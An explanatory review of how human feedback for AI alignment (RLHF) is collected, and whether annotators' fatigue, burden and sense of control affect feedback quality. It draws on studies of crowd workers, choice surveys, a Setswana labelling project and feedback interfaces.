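# Should the teacher's experience of giving feedback shape the choice of alignment method?

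## What do alignment methods ask of a teacher, and how is the teacher's experience measured?

Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as people want. Many alignment methods learn from people directly, since nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a kind tone. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge samples of a system's behaviour. Developers train a second model to predict those judgments, then train the system to behave in ways the model predicts people will favour. The teacher is the person whose feedback trains the system, and may be a paid annotator, a crowd worker, a study participant or someone using a product. Developers usually choose a method by its cost and by how well the trained system performs. It is less clear whether they should also consider the teacher's experience of giving feedback.

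A crowd worker comparing chatbot answers might see a question with two answers, A and B, side by side, and pick one of five options running from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used this layout in a half-hour task that paid 14 dollars an hour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had contractors compare several hundred to several thousand pairs of short video clips per task, at three to five seconds a pair, for up to five hours in total.

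### What each format asks for

Comparison is one of several feedback formats. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* and grouped feedback into five broad families.

| Format | What the teacher does | What the learner does with the response |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores one answer on its own, with a thumb up or down or on a scale such as 1 to 5 | Learns to predict the score |
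| Comparison | Reads two or more answers and picks or ranks them | Fits scores that put the preferred answer higher |
| Correction | Finds a fault and supplies something better | Trains on the improved version, or on the contrast between the two |
| Demonstration | Writes the whole answer or performs the whole task | Imitates it, or infers what goal would explain it |
| Written rule | States a principle or a constraint | Applies it to many answers, often through a second model acting as judge |

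A teacher who rates or compares answers only has to recognise a good one. Correcting and demonstrating are more demanding because the teacher has to imagine a new answer and then produce it. A teacher who writes a rule has to make it hold for cases they have never seen. The formats also differ in who decides when to give feedback. A crowd worker judges whatever pair of answers comes up next, while a chatbot user can press the thumb button or ignore it. If the user ignores it, the learner has to interpret the lack of feedback.

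How much an annotator writes to correct an answer varies a lot with the tool. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in production use at the Chinese AI company StepFun. The annotator reads the model's answer up to the first wrong token (a word or piece of a word), then clicks a replacement from the model's own list of candidates or types one. The tool discards everything after that point, and the model continues from the corrected text. The annotator repeats this until the answer is acceptable. In the accepted answers, the model had generated 97.0% of the tokens and the annotators had typed 0.9%. Each fix also produces a matched pair, the rejected token and the chosen one, which a learner can use much as it would use a comparison.

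### Why comparisons became the default

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without a scoring function. Demonstrations wouldn't work for a robot with too many joints for a human to steer. They also wanted non-experts to be able to teach in little time. That left ratings and comparisons, and they chose comparisons mainly because they found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores".

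The claim about ease was plausible, but the evidence for it was thin because it rested on the researchers' impression from doing the work. They didn't give anyone a workload questionnaire or publish a count of inconsistent scores. They tested scores against comparisons, but with a simulated teacher that knew the true reward exactly. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, and neither format was consistently better on Atari. The researchers' explanation for the robot result is that the size of the rewards varied widely, which makes exact scores hard for the learner to fit. The learner would have this difficulty even with a teacher who never tired.

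Comparisons are still the usual way to collect human preferences, though Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law". Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2026 version), describes graded scales like the crowd worker's, which developers typically reduce to a winner and a loser before training. Chat products add thumbs up and down, and image generators record which of several pictures a user picks. Much feedback now comes from AI judges, which compare answers under a written set of principles, called a constitution, or grade them against a rubric, a checklist for one particular prompt. Models now also write most demonstrations. Price is a large part of the reason. The textbook puts one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and one AI judgment at less than a cent. In 2017,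 Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage. Leading labs nonetheless treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people still supply the ground truth for evaluations.

### From answers to a reward model

The crowd worker's choices train a reward model, a model that predicts how highly people would rate a behaviour. It gives each answer a single number, r. The link between those numbers and the worker's choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

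P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(r(A) − r(B))))

Here b stands for how reliably the teacher picks the better option. At b = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as b grows the probability of picking the better option approaches 1. Suppose A is better than B by one point. A careful teacher with b = 3 picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−3), or about 95%. A careless teacher with b = 0.5 picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or about 62%.

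Training applies the formula in reverse, starting from people's choices alone and adjusting the scores until those choices are as probable as possible. The standard version for language models leaves out b, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, so the scores also absorb the teacher's reliability. A 95% preference for A produces a gap of three points, and a 62% preference produces a gap of half a point. The reward model trained on the careless teacher's choices still ranks A above B, but by a much smaller margin.

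Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. Under that assumption, the careful teacher picks A about 91% of the time, and no teacher picks A more than 95% of the time, however large the gap.

Researchers have extended the same idea to the other formats by treating a correction or a demonstration as a choice from a very large set of things the teacher could have done. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object that such models treat people as noisy but unbiased, and as constant over time. Energy and motivation change over a session, and a single value of b can't represent that change.

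### Noise and bias

The careless teacher's feedback is noisy, meaning it contains random errors that average out as more feedback comes in. If the errors are independent, a majority vote over a little more than forty of that teacher's answers is about as trustworthy as one answer from the careful teacher. More data can therefore correct for noise, but collecting it costs money.

Bias is error in a consistent direction, and collecting more feedback does not remove it. Suppose the careful teacher unknowingly gives longer answers a bonus of 1.5 points, and B is longer. The exponent now contains 3 × (1 − 1.5), and the teacher picks A, the better answer, only 18% of the time. A thousand more comparisons would increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong ranking. Reliability makes the result worse here, since the careless teacher with the same bias still picks A about 44% of the time.

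So the form a lapse takes matters a great deal. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, a 2023 review by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, lists habits that survey researchers know well, including favouring the first or last item shown and "satisficing", which means settling for a quick answer instead of a considered one. Some of these are easy to correct for. If a bored worker always clicks the left-hand answer, shuffling the sides turns those clicks into noise. But a worker who skims and picks whichever answer looks longer introduces a bias that shuffling cannot remove.

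Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI feedback is low-noise and high-bias. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give reason to doubt that human data is low-bias. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that could be carelessness, since a person who rates at random averages about 50 and pulls extreme scores towards the middle. But that pull is itself a bias, and collecting more ratings from the same people would not remove it. Lambert's rule may still hold as a comparison with AI judges, but it is a poor basis for assuming that a teacher's errors cancel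 out.

### Measuring the quality of feedback

Feedback quality means how accurate, consistent and informative the feedback is as training data. Researchers check it in three main ways.

Measuring a teacher's accuracy requires a known target. Games and simulated robot tasks have one, so Christiano and colleagues could compare real people with a simulated teacher that made no mistakes. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the simulated teacher's to equally efficient, except on one task where the humans did better.

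For most chatbot answers no such target exists, so researchers measure agreement between teachers instead. Kaufmann and colleagues cite early language-model work by Ziegler and colleagues, in which the researchers and their hired labellers agreed on 38% of items in a sentiment task and 46% in a summarisation task. The labellers were choosing the best of four texts, so guessing would give 25%. The researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time, on a small subset. Low agreement can come from carelessness or, equally, from a real difference in taste.

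The third check is to repeat an item and see whether the same person gives the same answer. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With ten people these percentages are rough, but the pattern is what the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, since a smaller gap in quality between two answers brings the odds of choosing either one closer to even.

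A teacher can pass the repeat test and still mislead the learner. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative", and so consistently judges the wrong quality. Developers ultimately want fidelity, meaning a close match between the learned reward or behaviour and what the teacher values on reflection. Accuracy, agreement and consistency are proxies for it.

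### Measuring the teacher's experience

The teacher's experience is worth measuring for two separate reasons. A bad experience may make the data worse, which experiments can test. The experience may also matter for the teacher's own sake, even if it has no effect on the data. A developer who accepts only the first reason can ignore the experience once quality control catches the errors.

The teacher's experience has at least three parts. Burden is the effort, tiredness or distress involved in giving feedback. Sense of control is the teacher's feeling that they decide when and how to give feedback and that they influence the learner. Satisfaction is how content the teacher is with the process, not with the model's answers.

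The standard instrument for measuring burden is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that NASA credits to Sandra Hart of its Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People rate a task they have just done on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The original scoring weights the scales by their importance to the task, but many researchers now use the unweighted average, known as the raw TLX. If the crowd worker gives ratings of 70, 10, 50, 30, 60 and 40 out of 100, the raw score is 43. The separate scales are also worth reading, because a colleague who found the work easy but infuriating could get the same score.

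Scores from different studies are rarely comparable because they use different scales. *Just Like This* (2026), a study of a graphics interface, used sliders from 0 to 100. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) used a scale from 0 to 20, and *CQA-Eval* (2025), which had annotators judge medical answers, used a seven-point scale. Comparing two feedback formats is safest when the same people rate both on the same form.

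None of the NASA-TLX's six scales covers control, so researchers who want to measure it have to add their own questions. *Just Like This* had separate seven-point items for agency and for preference. Such items are less well tested than the NASA-TLX, and two studies that both report "control" may have measured different things. The NASA-TLX also doesn't cover usability, so *RecalibrateGPT* (2026) paired it with the System Usability Scale, a short standard questionnaire about how easy a product is to use, for 12 people trying a chat interface meant to reduce fatigue. But usability scores describe the tool, and a teacher who finds it easy to use may still find giving feedback miserable.

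A teacher can also find a more demanding format more satisfying. One annotator in *CQA-Eval* preferred judging answers sentence by sentence, although it was "more mentally demanding", because the annotations had more depth. A developer who considered only workload would have chosen the other format for this person.

Timing is another weakness. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) notes that people fill in the NASA-TLX after they finish, so the crowd worker gives one set of ratings for the whole afternoon, from memory. Metz and colleagues suggest asking at regular intervals during the session and logging response times, which takes no effort from the teacher. But response times alone are ambiguous. A worker who takes twenty seconds per pair at two o'clock and eight seconds at five may have become practised or may have stopped reading. Researchers need to check the answers, for example by repeating items,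 to tell which.

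## Does tiredness make feedback worse?

Tiredness can build up within a single sitting or over the months of a long project. Crowd workers' accuracy hardly changes over months. There are some signs that it declines within a sitting, but most of the evidence comes from tasks unlike comparing chatbot answers. Other factors, such as outside deadlines and changes in the learner, can look like tiredness, while the workers' own learning and the departure of weak workers can hide it.

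### Months of the same task

The largest body of evidence on long-term work comes from three image-labelling projects on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017) analysed nearly nine million annotations made over three to nine months. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other people's questions and answers. The busiest 1% of those describing images worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

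The researchers followed everyone who had completed at least 100 tasks, from the first task to the last. Average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, but rose from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking. Checkers also became about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds an item to 3.4. The descriptions became a little more repetitive, with the share of unique word pairs falling from 82.4% to 78.4%, and about 7% of describers wrote phrases so generic that they would fit almost any picture. Other workers voted on whether each description was accurate, and a generic phrase can be accurate, so the accuracy figures miss this kind of corner-cutting.

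Workers' accuracy might have stayed steady only because they were doing just enough to get paid. Hata and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,134 workers, who made 676,628 yes-or-no judgments about image descriptions. The researchers hid questions with known answers among the rest and scored each worker on the last 30 of them. Some workers needed a score of 96% to have their work accepted, which allows one mistake in 30, while others needed only 70%. In each group, only some workers could see their score.

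The four groups' average accuracy ranged from 93.3% to 95.2%, and neither the threshold nor its visibility made a statistically significant difference. If workers were aiming for the minimum, those with the 70% threshold should have let their accuracy slip. The stricter 96% threshold did change who stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced it and could see their score, 200 stopped working once they fell below it.

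A project's average quality can therefore hold up because weak workers leave, even if nobody improves. Their leaving can't explain the flat accuracy over months, because for that result the researchers compared each worker's early tasks with their later ones. But the 100-task minimum leaves out anyone who got tired of the job and quit within the first few hours. Learning is harder to rule out, because the checkers clearly became more skilled, and that could have offset some tiredness.

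Averages over months also can't show tiredness that a night's sleep cures. A worker whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% every evening and recovered by morning would still average a steady 90%. These workers also chose when to stop and rest, which Hata and colleagues offer as one explanation for the stability. An annotator on a fixed shift may not have that choice.

### Decline within a single sitting

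Evidence that answers get worse within a sitting comes from Stack Exchange, a network of sites where volunteers answer mostly technical questions. Ferrara, Alipourfard and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics of Content Quality in Collaborative Knowledge Production*, divided millions of answers from 2008 to 2014 into sessions, each ending when someone went more than 100 minutes without posting. In sessions of four answers, askers chose about 36% of first answers as the most helpful, but less than 33.5% of last answers. Across sessions of several lengths, last answers were about 20% shorter than first answers and had roughly 10% fewer links and lines of code.

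The researchers then shuffled the gaps between each person's answers, keeping the answers in their original order, and divided them into sessions again. The decline disappeared, so it depends on when people actually paused and isn't a side effect of mixing prolific and occasional users.

Over the long run, the share of answers that askers accepted rose with experience, from about 25% for the least experienced tenth of users to 40% for the most experienced tenth. Some of that difference is probably due to learning, and some, as Ferrara and colleagues point out, comes from poor performers dropping out. Within a session, though, veterans' performance declined about as much as novices'.

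The researchers suspect tiredness, boredom or loss of attention, but they didn't measure any of these. Volunteers choose which questions to answer and may start with the ones they know best, which would produce the same decline even if they never tired. A paid annotator has to judge whatever pair comes next, so the Stack Exchange figures may overstate the decline in annotation work. They could also understate it, since 97% of sessions contained five answers or fewer.

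### Repeated choices in surveys

Choice surveys come closer to the comparisons in RLHF. Transport researchers, for example, ask drivers to choose repeatedly between a slow free lane and a faster tolled one. In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) reanalysed five such surveys from several countries, with 8 to 16 choices per person. In effect, they estimated a separate value of b, the reliability term in the Bradley-Terry formula, for each position in the sequence, with the first value fixed at 1. Each respondent saw the choices in random order, so the hard ones couldn't bunch together at the end.

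Reliability didn't fall steadily in any of the surveys. In one sample of 1,110 people in Atlanta, it rose to 1.23 by the eighth choice, which suggests that people were learning how to answer. Among 1,725 Danish non-commuters, however, it fell sharply to 0.35 on the second choice. Hess and colleagues traced this drop to the first question, where unusually many people had picked the left-hand option. This made their answers easy to predict, so reliability looked high at first and then seemed to collapse when people began to weigh the options.

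The worry about fatigue in these surveys comes largely from a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly, which used a single dataset and found that errors increased over as many as 16 choices. Daly and the other researchers on the later study suggest that repetition may have been the problem. The 1994 survey built its pairs from only nine options per person, so the same options kept reappearing. An annotator who compares several answers to one prompt faces similar repetition. Other early studies had mixed results, and several found that people learned over the first six to ten choices and then tired.

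Averages can also hide fatigue in a minority of people. In *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015) asked 624 people across the island of Ireland to make 16 choices about protecting rare fish. When the researchers assumed that everyone followed the same pattern, reliability was about 12% lower in the last four choices than in the previous four. That small change would lower the careful teacher's accuracy in the Bradley-Terry example from 95% to about 93%.

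The researchers then allowed for different patterns in different people. About two-thirds of respondents had stable preferences throughout. Most of the others changed twice, once early on, presumably while learning, and again towards the end. In the fitted model, people whose preferences shifted gave far more weight to cost in the early and late choices than in the middle ones. They may have been falling back on price to simplify an unfamiliar or tedious decision. If so, tiredness would bias their choices as well as make them noisier.

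These surveys give good reason to doubt that people's answers get worse within the first dozen comparisons. But sixteen choices is a short task by annotation standards, so the surveys are weak evidence about the third hour of work.

### Falling agreement in the Setswana study

A recent labelling project did show a large decline over several weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students, all native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, label 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students trained on 65 tweets and then labelled the rest in seven batches of 500.

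The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa, a score that is 0 when people agree only as often as random guessers would and 1 when they always agree. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels, that means two students gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time at first and 68% by the end. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on the usual scale, so that figure alone would not have shown the decline.

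Abdulmumin and colleagues looked for signs that the students were labelling without paying attention. One such sign is a run of identical labels, such as neutral five times in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. The increase was clear for two of the three students, and their long runs became more common from the fifth batch on, when agreement was falling fastest.

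This is suggestive, but runs also occur by chance. With the mix of labels in the finished dataset, runs of the same label would average about 1.6 tweets if the tweets were in random order. If the neutral share rose from 42% to 55%, the average would be nearly 1.8 by chance alone. A tired student who defaults to neutral would raise the neutral share, but so would a batch that happened to contain more neutral tweets.

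Speed was a poor warning sign of careless labelling. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the biggest jump in speed came between the first and second batches, when agreement was steady. By the time agreement dropped sharply, speed had levelled off. The students also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on. A developer who flagged fast workers would more often have caught people who had sped up through practice than people who were being careless.

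The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label on the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues think that students who label a tweet at the same moment have similar energy and a similar sense of where the boundaries between labels lie. That doesn't fit the figures very well, because energy and standards should drift gradually, yet agreement drops at the one-minute mark and is then the same at half an hour as at half a day. Three people can hardly label 901 tweets within a minute of one another unless they are moving through the batch together. The software hid their labels from one another, but students in the same room could have talked. Conferring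 would explain the kappa of 0.98, which is remarkably high for a task in which the line between negative and neutral is often unclear. If they did confer, the early labels were less independent than they appeared, and part of the decline in agreement reflects the end of joint work.

Outside deadlines are another possible explanation. The first three batches fell during ordinary lectures in March. The fifth coincided with tests and assignment deadlines in April, and the seventh took place over a month of preparation for the end of the semester. In the seventh batch, the average tweet received its last label more than 20 days after its first. The students may have been tired from their coursework, or just short of time. The tweets themselves were probably not the cause, since neither their length nor how certain it was that they were in Setswana made much difference to agreement.

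Nobody can separate these causes with only three students working on the same schedule. The study is good evidence that feedback quality can fall a long way during a project, but much weaker evidence that labelling tweets tired the students.

### When the learner changes

The tweets stayed the same however the students labelled them, but in many alignment methods the learner improves as the teacher works. Earlier researchers noticed that people training an agent give less feedback over time. This could be tiredness, but it could also be a reasonable reaction to a learner that needs less help.

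*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment whose results tiredness can't explain. Crowd workers were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a scolding and a mild shock) to +50 (praise and treats). The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour, so it wasn't learning from the feedback. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every group's dog took the same passable route.

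The workers rated the same first step on that route by whether the dog had improved. The median rating was +24 when the dog had been bad before, −23.5 when it had been passable all along, and −18 when it had been good. All the workers had given feedback for the same number of rounds, so the amount of feedback they had given doesn't explain the difference.

MacGlashan and colleagues describe this with a quantity called the advantage:

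A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is how well things turn out if the learner takes action a in situation s, and V is how well they turn out if it follows its current habits. The action's advantage is Q minus V. Suppose a dog can take three routes, worth 0, 5 and 10 points. The middle route has an advantage of about +5 and deserves praise while the dog habitually takes the worst route, but its advantage falls to −5 and it deserves a scolding once the dog has learned the best one. The best route's advantage shrinks towards zero as the dog adopts it, so a teacher who follows this rule gradually stops giving praise.

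An algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed score for each action can misinterpret that silence and unlearn good behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm that treats feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better or worse an action is than the learner's current behaviour, and used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot.

Comparisons reduce this problem, because the teacher sees both options and doesn't have to remember how the learner used to behave. But as a model improves, its two answers to a prompt may become harder to tell apart. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the careful teacher picks the better answer 95% of the time when the gap is one point, but only about 65% when it is 0.2. Agreement between teachers would then fall over the project even if they were no more tired than at the start. A developer can check for this by mixing in some pairs from early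 in training. If teachers agree on those pairs as often as they did before, the teachers haven't changed.

### How a shared mood could cause bias

If one teacher is irritable on Monday and another on Thursday, the effects of their moods largely cancel out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that the effects don't cancel out when many raters work under the same stressful conditions. They have no data on whether this happens, but they work out what would follow if it did.

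Suppose calm raters are evenly split between answers A and B, where A is more soothing. Distressed raters supply a fifth of the labels and pick A 65% of the time. The overall share choosing A is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 65%, or 53%. Collecting more labels from the same workforce would not change that share. A reward model trained on these labels would score A about 0.12 points higher than B.

Training can magnify this small lead. In the standard theory, the final model's odds of producing A over B grow by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple.

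Shared conditions also make the problem harder to detect. If a thousand raters work in groups of 200, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much independent information as 48 separate people. The correlation doesn't enlarge the shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure. Checking agreement doesn't help much either, because raters whose standards shift together still agree with one another. A simple agreement score showed that the Setswana students had drifted apart, but a workforce that became steadily more lenient together could pass the same check.

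Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters under prolonged strain will favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people view violent and abusive material, and little comes from preference ranking. They say their hypothesis would be less likely if raters' choices stayed stable through a session and across months, after accounting for topic, model version and instructions. Public datasets rarely allow that test because they usually don't record breaks, workload or time on task.

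### Evidence from feedback on language models

Ghafouri and colleagues didn't measure tiredness, so their finding that removing inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of harm verdicts isn't direct evidence of its effects. The study's details also give reason for caution about the size of the effect. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided that by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings, and counted a high ratio as inconsistent.

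This measure can make careful raters look less consistent. A rater who gives every prompt about self-harm 100 looks perfectly consistent, while one who scores mild and severe cases differently looks less so. Some of the reported link between consistency and strictness may come from the measure.

The 13.2-point figure also overstates the shift in ratings. It is the gap between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. To count flipped verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters. The majority verdict differed from that of panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts when the panels included only consistent raters, and on 11 when they included only inconsistent ones. Some of these flips may be chance, because small panels will disagree on borderline prompts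 whoever is on them. Removing a random half of the raters would show how many flips to expect by chance.

One person in the study rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency among 97 raters, and the theme of the prompt mattered more than who was rating. Inconsistency also persisted among people who passed attention checks, which makes carelessness less likely to explain all of it. Tiredness remains a possible cause, but so does the researchers' own explanation, that many people have no settled opinion to report.

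*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports fatigue figures for annotators comparing pairs of language-model answers. Five annotators made either-or choices, five used a five-point scale, and five used sliders to show how strongly they supported and opposed each answer. Quality fell by 0.08 an hour with either-or choices, 0.06 with the scale and 0.03 with the sliders.

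These numbers are weak evidence. Groups of five may differ because of who is in them, and Du gives no margins of error and doesn't say what a unit of quality is. If quality runs from 0 to 1, the either-or group would have lost 0.4 in five hours, far more than any decline in the larger studies. Setting several sliders also took less time per pair than picking a winner, 38 seconds against 45, which is surprising. The result justifies running a larger trial, but it is a poor reason to change format.

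### Would breaks or varied tasks help?

Ferrara and colleagues suggest software that recommends a break when someone's work starts to get worse. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest a discussion or a rest when runs of identical labels average more than 1.8 labels. Neither team tested its idea. The second could set off many false alarms, because chance alone produces an average close to 1.8.

The Stack Exchange data offer indirect support for breaks. Answers written at the start of a session, after a pause of at least 100 minutes, were better than those written at the end. But people chose when to pause, and may have come back only when they felt fresh or saw a question they liked. Hata and colleagues cite earlier research in which people misjudged how long they needed to rest and resumed work before they had recovered. Scheduled breaks might therefore work better than voluntary ones, if they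 are long enough.

A proper trial would randomly assign annotators to different schedules and give them the same pairs in random order. Some pairs would appear twice, so researchers could compare each annotator's consistency early and late in a shift. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between the two appearances so annotators don't remember their first answer.

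Agreement between annotators would be a risky way to judge the result. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that everyone finish a batch within 48 hours or label together in live sessions, and either would probably raise agreement. But people who label together may confer or share a mood, and their labels would then agree more without better reflecting what each person values.

Switching tasks could relieve boredom, but some tasks could make the feedback worse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that a worker who rotates from moderating violent content to comparing chatbot answers may still be distressed while comparing them. That worker might give better feedback by only comparing answers, even if the day is duller.

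Showing answers in random order is an easier precaution. If annotators judge one model's answers in the morning and another's in the afternoon, and tired people give lower ratings, the second model will look worse than it is. Mixing the two models' answers throughout the day prevents this, although it can't remove a habit such as favouring longer answers.

Changing the raters' schedule is worth trying before changing the feedback format, because it keeps new data comparable with what the developer already has. A new schedule will help if people judge well in the first hour, badly in the third, and well again after a rest. If they contradict themselves as often on the first pairs of the morning as they do later in the day, more rest won't fix the problem, and the developer will have to change the question raters are asked.

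## Does feeling in control change the feedback people give?

Teachers control their feedback when they can choose when to respond, what to respond to, or how to respond. The control they feel may not match the control they have. For example, a crowd worker may never notice the skip button, or a teacher may adjust a slider without knowing that it isn't connected to anything.

Having control and feeling in control could affect feedback in different ways. Having a choice changes what the learner receives, because a teacher will pick different moments and comparisons than a computer would. Feeling in control could change how carefully people answer, and people can get frustrated without it. Most experiments give people more choice and then ask how they feel, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Simulated teachers help isolate the effect of choice because they can choose but have no feelings.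 Fake controls help isolate the effect of the feeling because they can make people feel in control without giving them any choice.

### Choosing when to respond

Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used virtual reality to test the effect of letting people choose when to give feedback. Their 44 participants sorted crates in a simulated workshop while a humanoid robot fetched and carried, crossing paths with two other robots. Participants gave a thumbs up or down to the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" The question appeared for 21 participants at every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt, while the other 23 opened it whenever they liked. After a session of up to 15 minutes, everyone filled in the NASA-TLX and short questionnaires about how safe and how much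 in control they felt.

The prompted group gave more feedback, averaging 9.2 responses per person against 5.2 in the group that started its own, with no credible difference in workload or in the time each response took. But 93% of the prompted responses were positive, against 78% of the self-started ones. Multiplying these averages suggests that people without prompts complained about twice as often, roughly 1.2 times each against 0.6.

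Self-started feedback also tracked people's sense of safety more closely. In the fitted model, feeling one unit safer on the questionnaire's normalised scale nearly tripled the odds of a thumbs up in the self-starting group, but raised them by about 7% in the prompted group. The size of that difference is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 1.9 on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no difference. That interval is probably too narrow, because the model treats responses from the same person as independent.

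Coroiu and colleagues also suggest that self-started feedback was more sensitive to physical danger, but their estimates don't support this. People in the prompted group gave slightly fewer thumbs up after the robot had come close to hitting them, while the self-starting group showed almost no such relationship. Neither the prompted group's decrease nor the difference between the groups was clearly distinguishable from zero.

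Timing may explain the result about perceived safety. The prompt appeared as the robot completed a delivery, when people may be inclined to approve, while the button was available when someone felt crowded. Prompting people right after every close pass might collect the same complaints without letting them choose when to respond. Researchers could test this by showing two people identical robot movements, letting one choose when to respond, and prompting the other at the same moments.

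Coroiu and colleagues detected no link in either group between how in control people felt and the feedback they gave. They don't report whether people who chose when to give feedback felt more in control than people who waited for a prompt.

Four more people finished the session without giving any feedback, and the researchers excluded them without saying which group they were in. Staying silent is easier when people aren't prompted to respond. If all four were in the self-starting group, it lost four of its 27 members, perhaps the ones with the least to complain about, and the remaining feedback would make the group look more critical than it was. No robot learned from any of these responses, so nobody knows which group's feedback would have trained a better one.

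### Choosing what to compare

In ordinary RLHF, teachers don't choose which behaviours they compare. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an interface that lets them choose, described in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A circular chart groups short clips of a simulated robot by how similar its movements are. The teacher selects two groups, removes any clip that doesn't belong, and picks the better group. Coloured lines show past comparisons, and grey lines suggest new ones where the system's reward models disagree.

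Ten people who used reinforcement learning in their daily work tried both this interface and ordinary pairwise comparison, with 21 minutes on each to teach a one-legged robot to hop to the right. They gave 86.7% more preferences with the new interface, and 10.8% of those were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairwise comparison. Robots trained with the new interface earned an average reward of 1,043 points, compared with 648, but the difference was not statistically significant. The new interface produced the better robot for seven of the ten people.

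When a teacher prefers one group of clips to another, the software turns that judgment into as many pairwise preferences as the larger group has clips. A choice between a group of six and a group of four becomes six preferences, so the 86.7% increase in preferences doesn't mean that people made 86.7% more judgments. If a choice is wrong, several of its preferences may be wrong for the same reason, and those errors won't average out as separate mistakes would.

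Nine of the ten participants said they had more control with the new interface, but they also found it harder to use. The person who trained the best robot called it "more cognitively demanding". The interface also gave people an overview of the behaviours and a record of their earlier choices, so the study doesn't show that feeling in control produced the better robots. Participants were also only partly free to choose, because the researchers had asked them to follow the system's suggestions two-thirds of the time.

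A simulation in the same paper better isolates the effect of choice. Kompatscher and colleagues programmed three simulated teachers. An algorithm selected pairs for the first to compare and groups for the second. The third compared groups it chose itself, spread evenly from the worst behaviour to the best. When all three supplied the same number of preferences across six tasks, the robots' average normalised scores were 0.58 for pairs, about 0 for the algorithm's groups and 0.92 for the teacher's own groups. Choosing groups clearly worked better than receiving them, but its advantage over pairs was not statistically significant.

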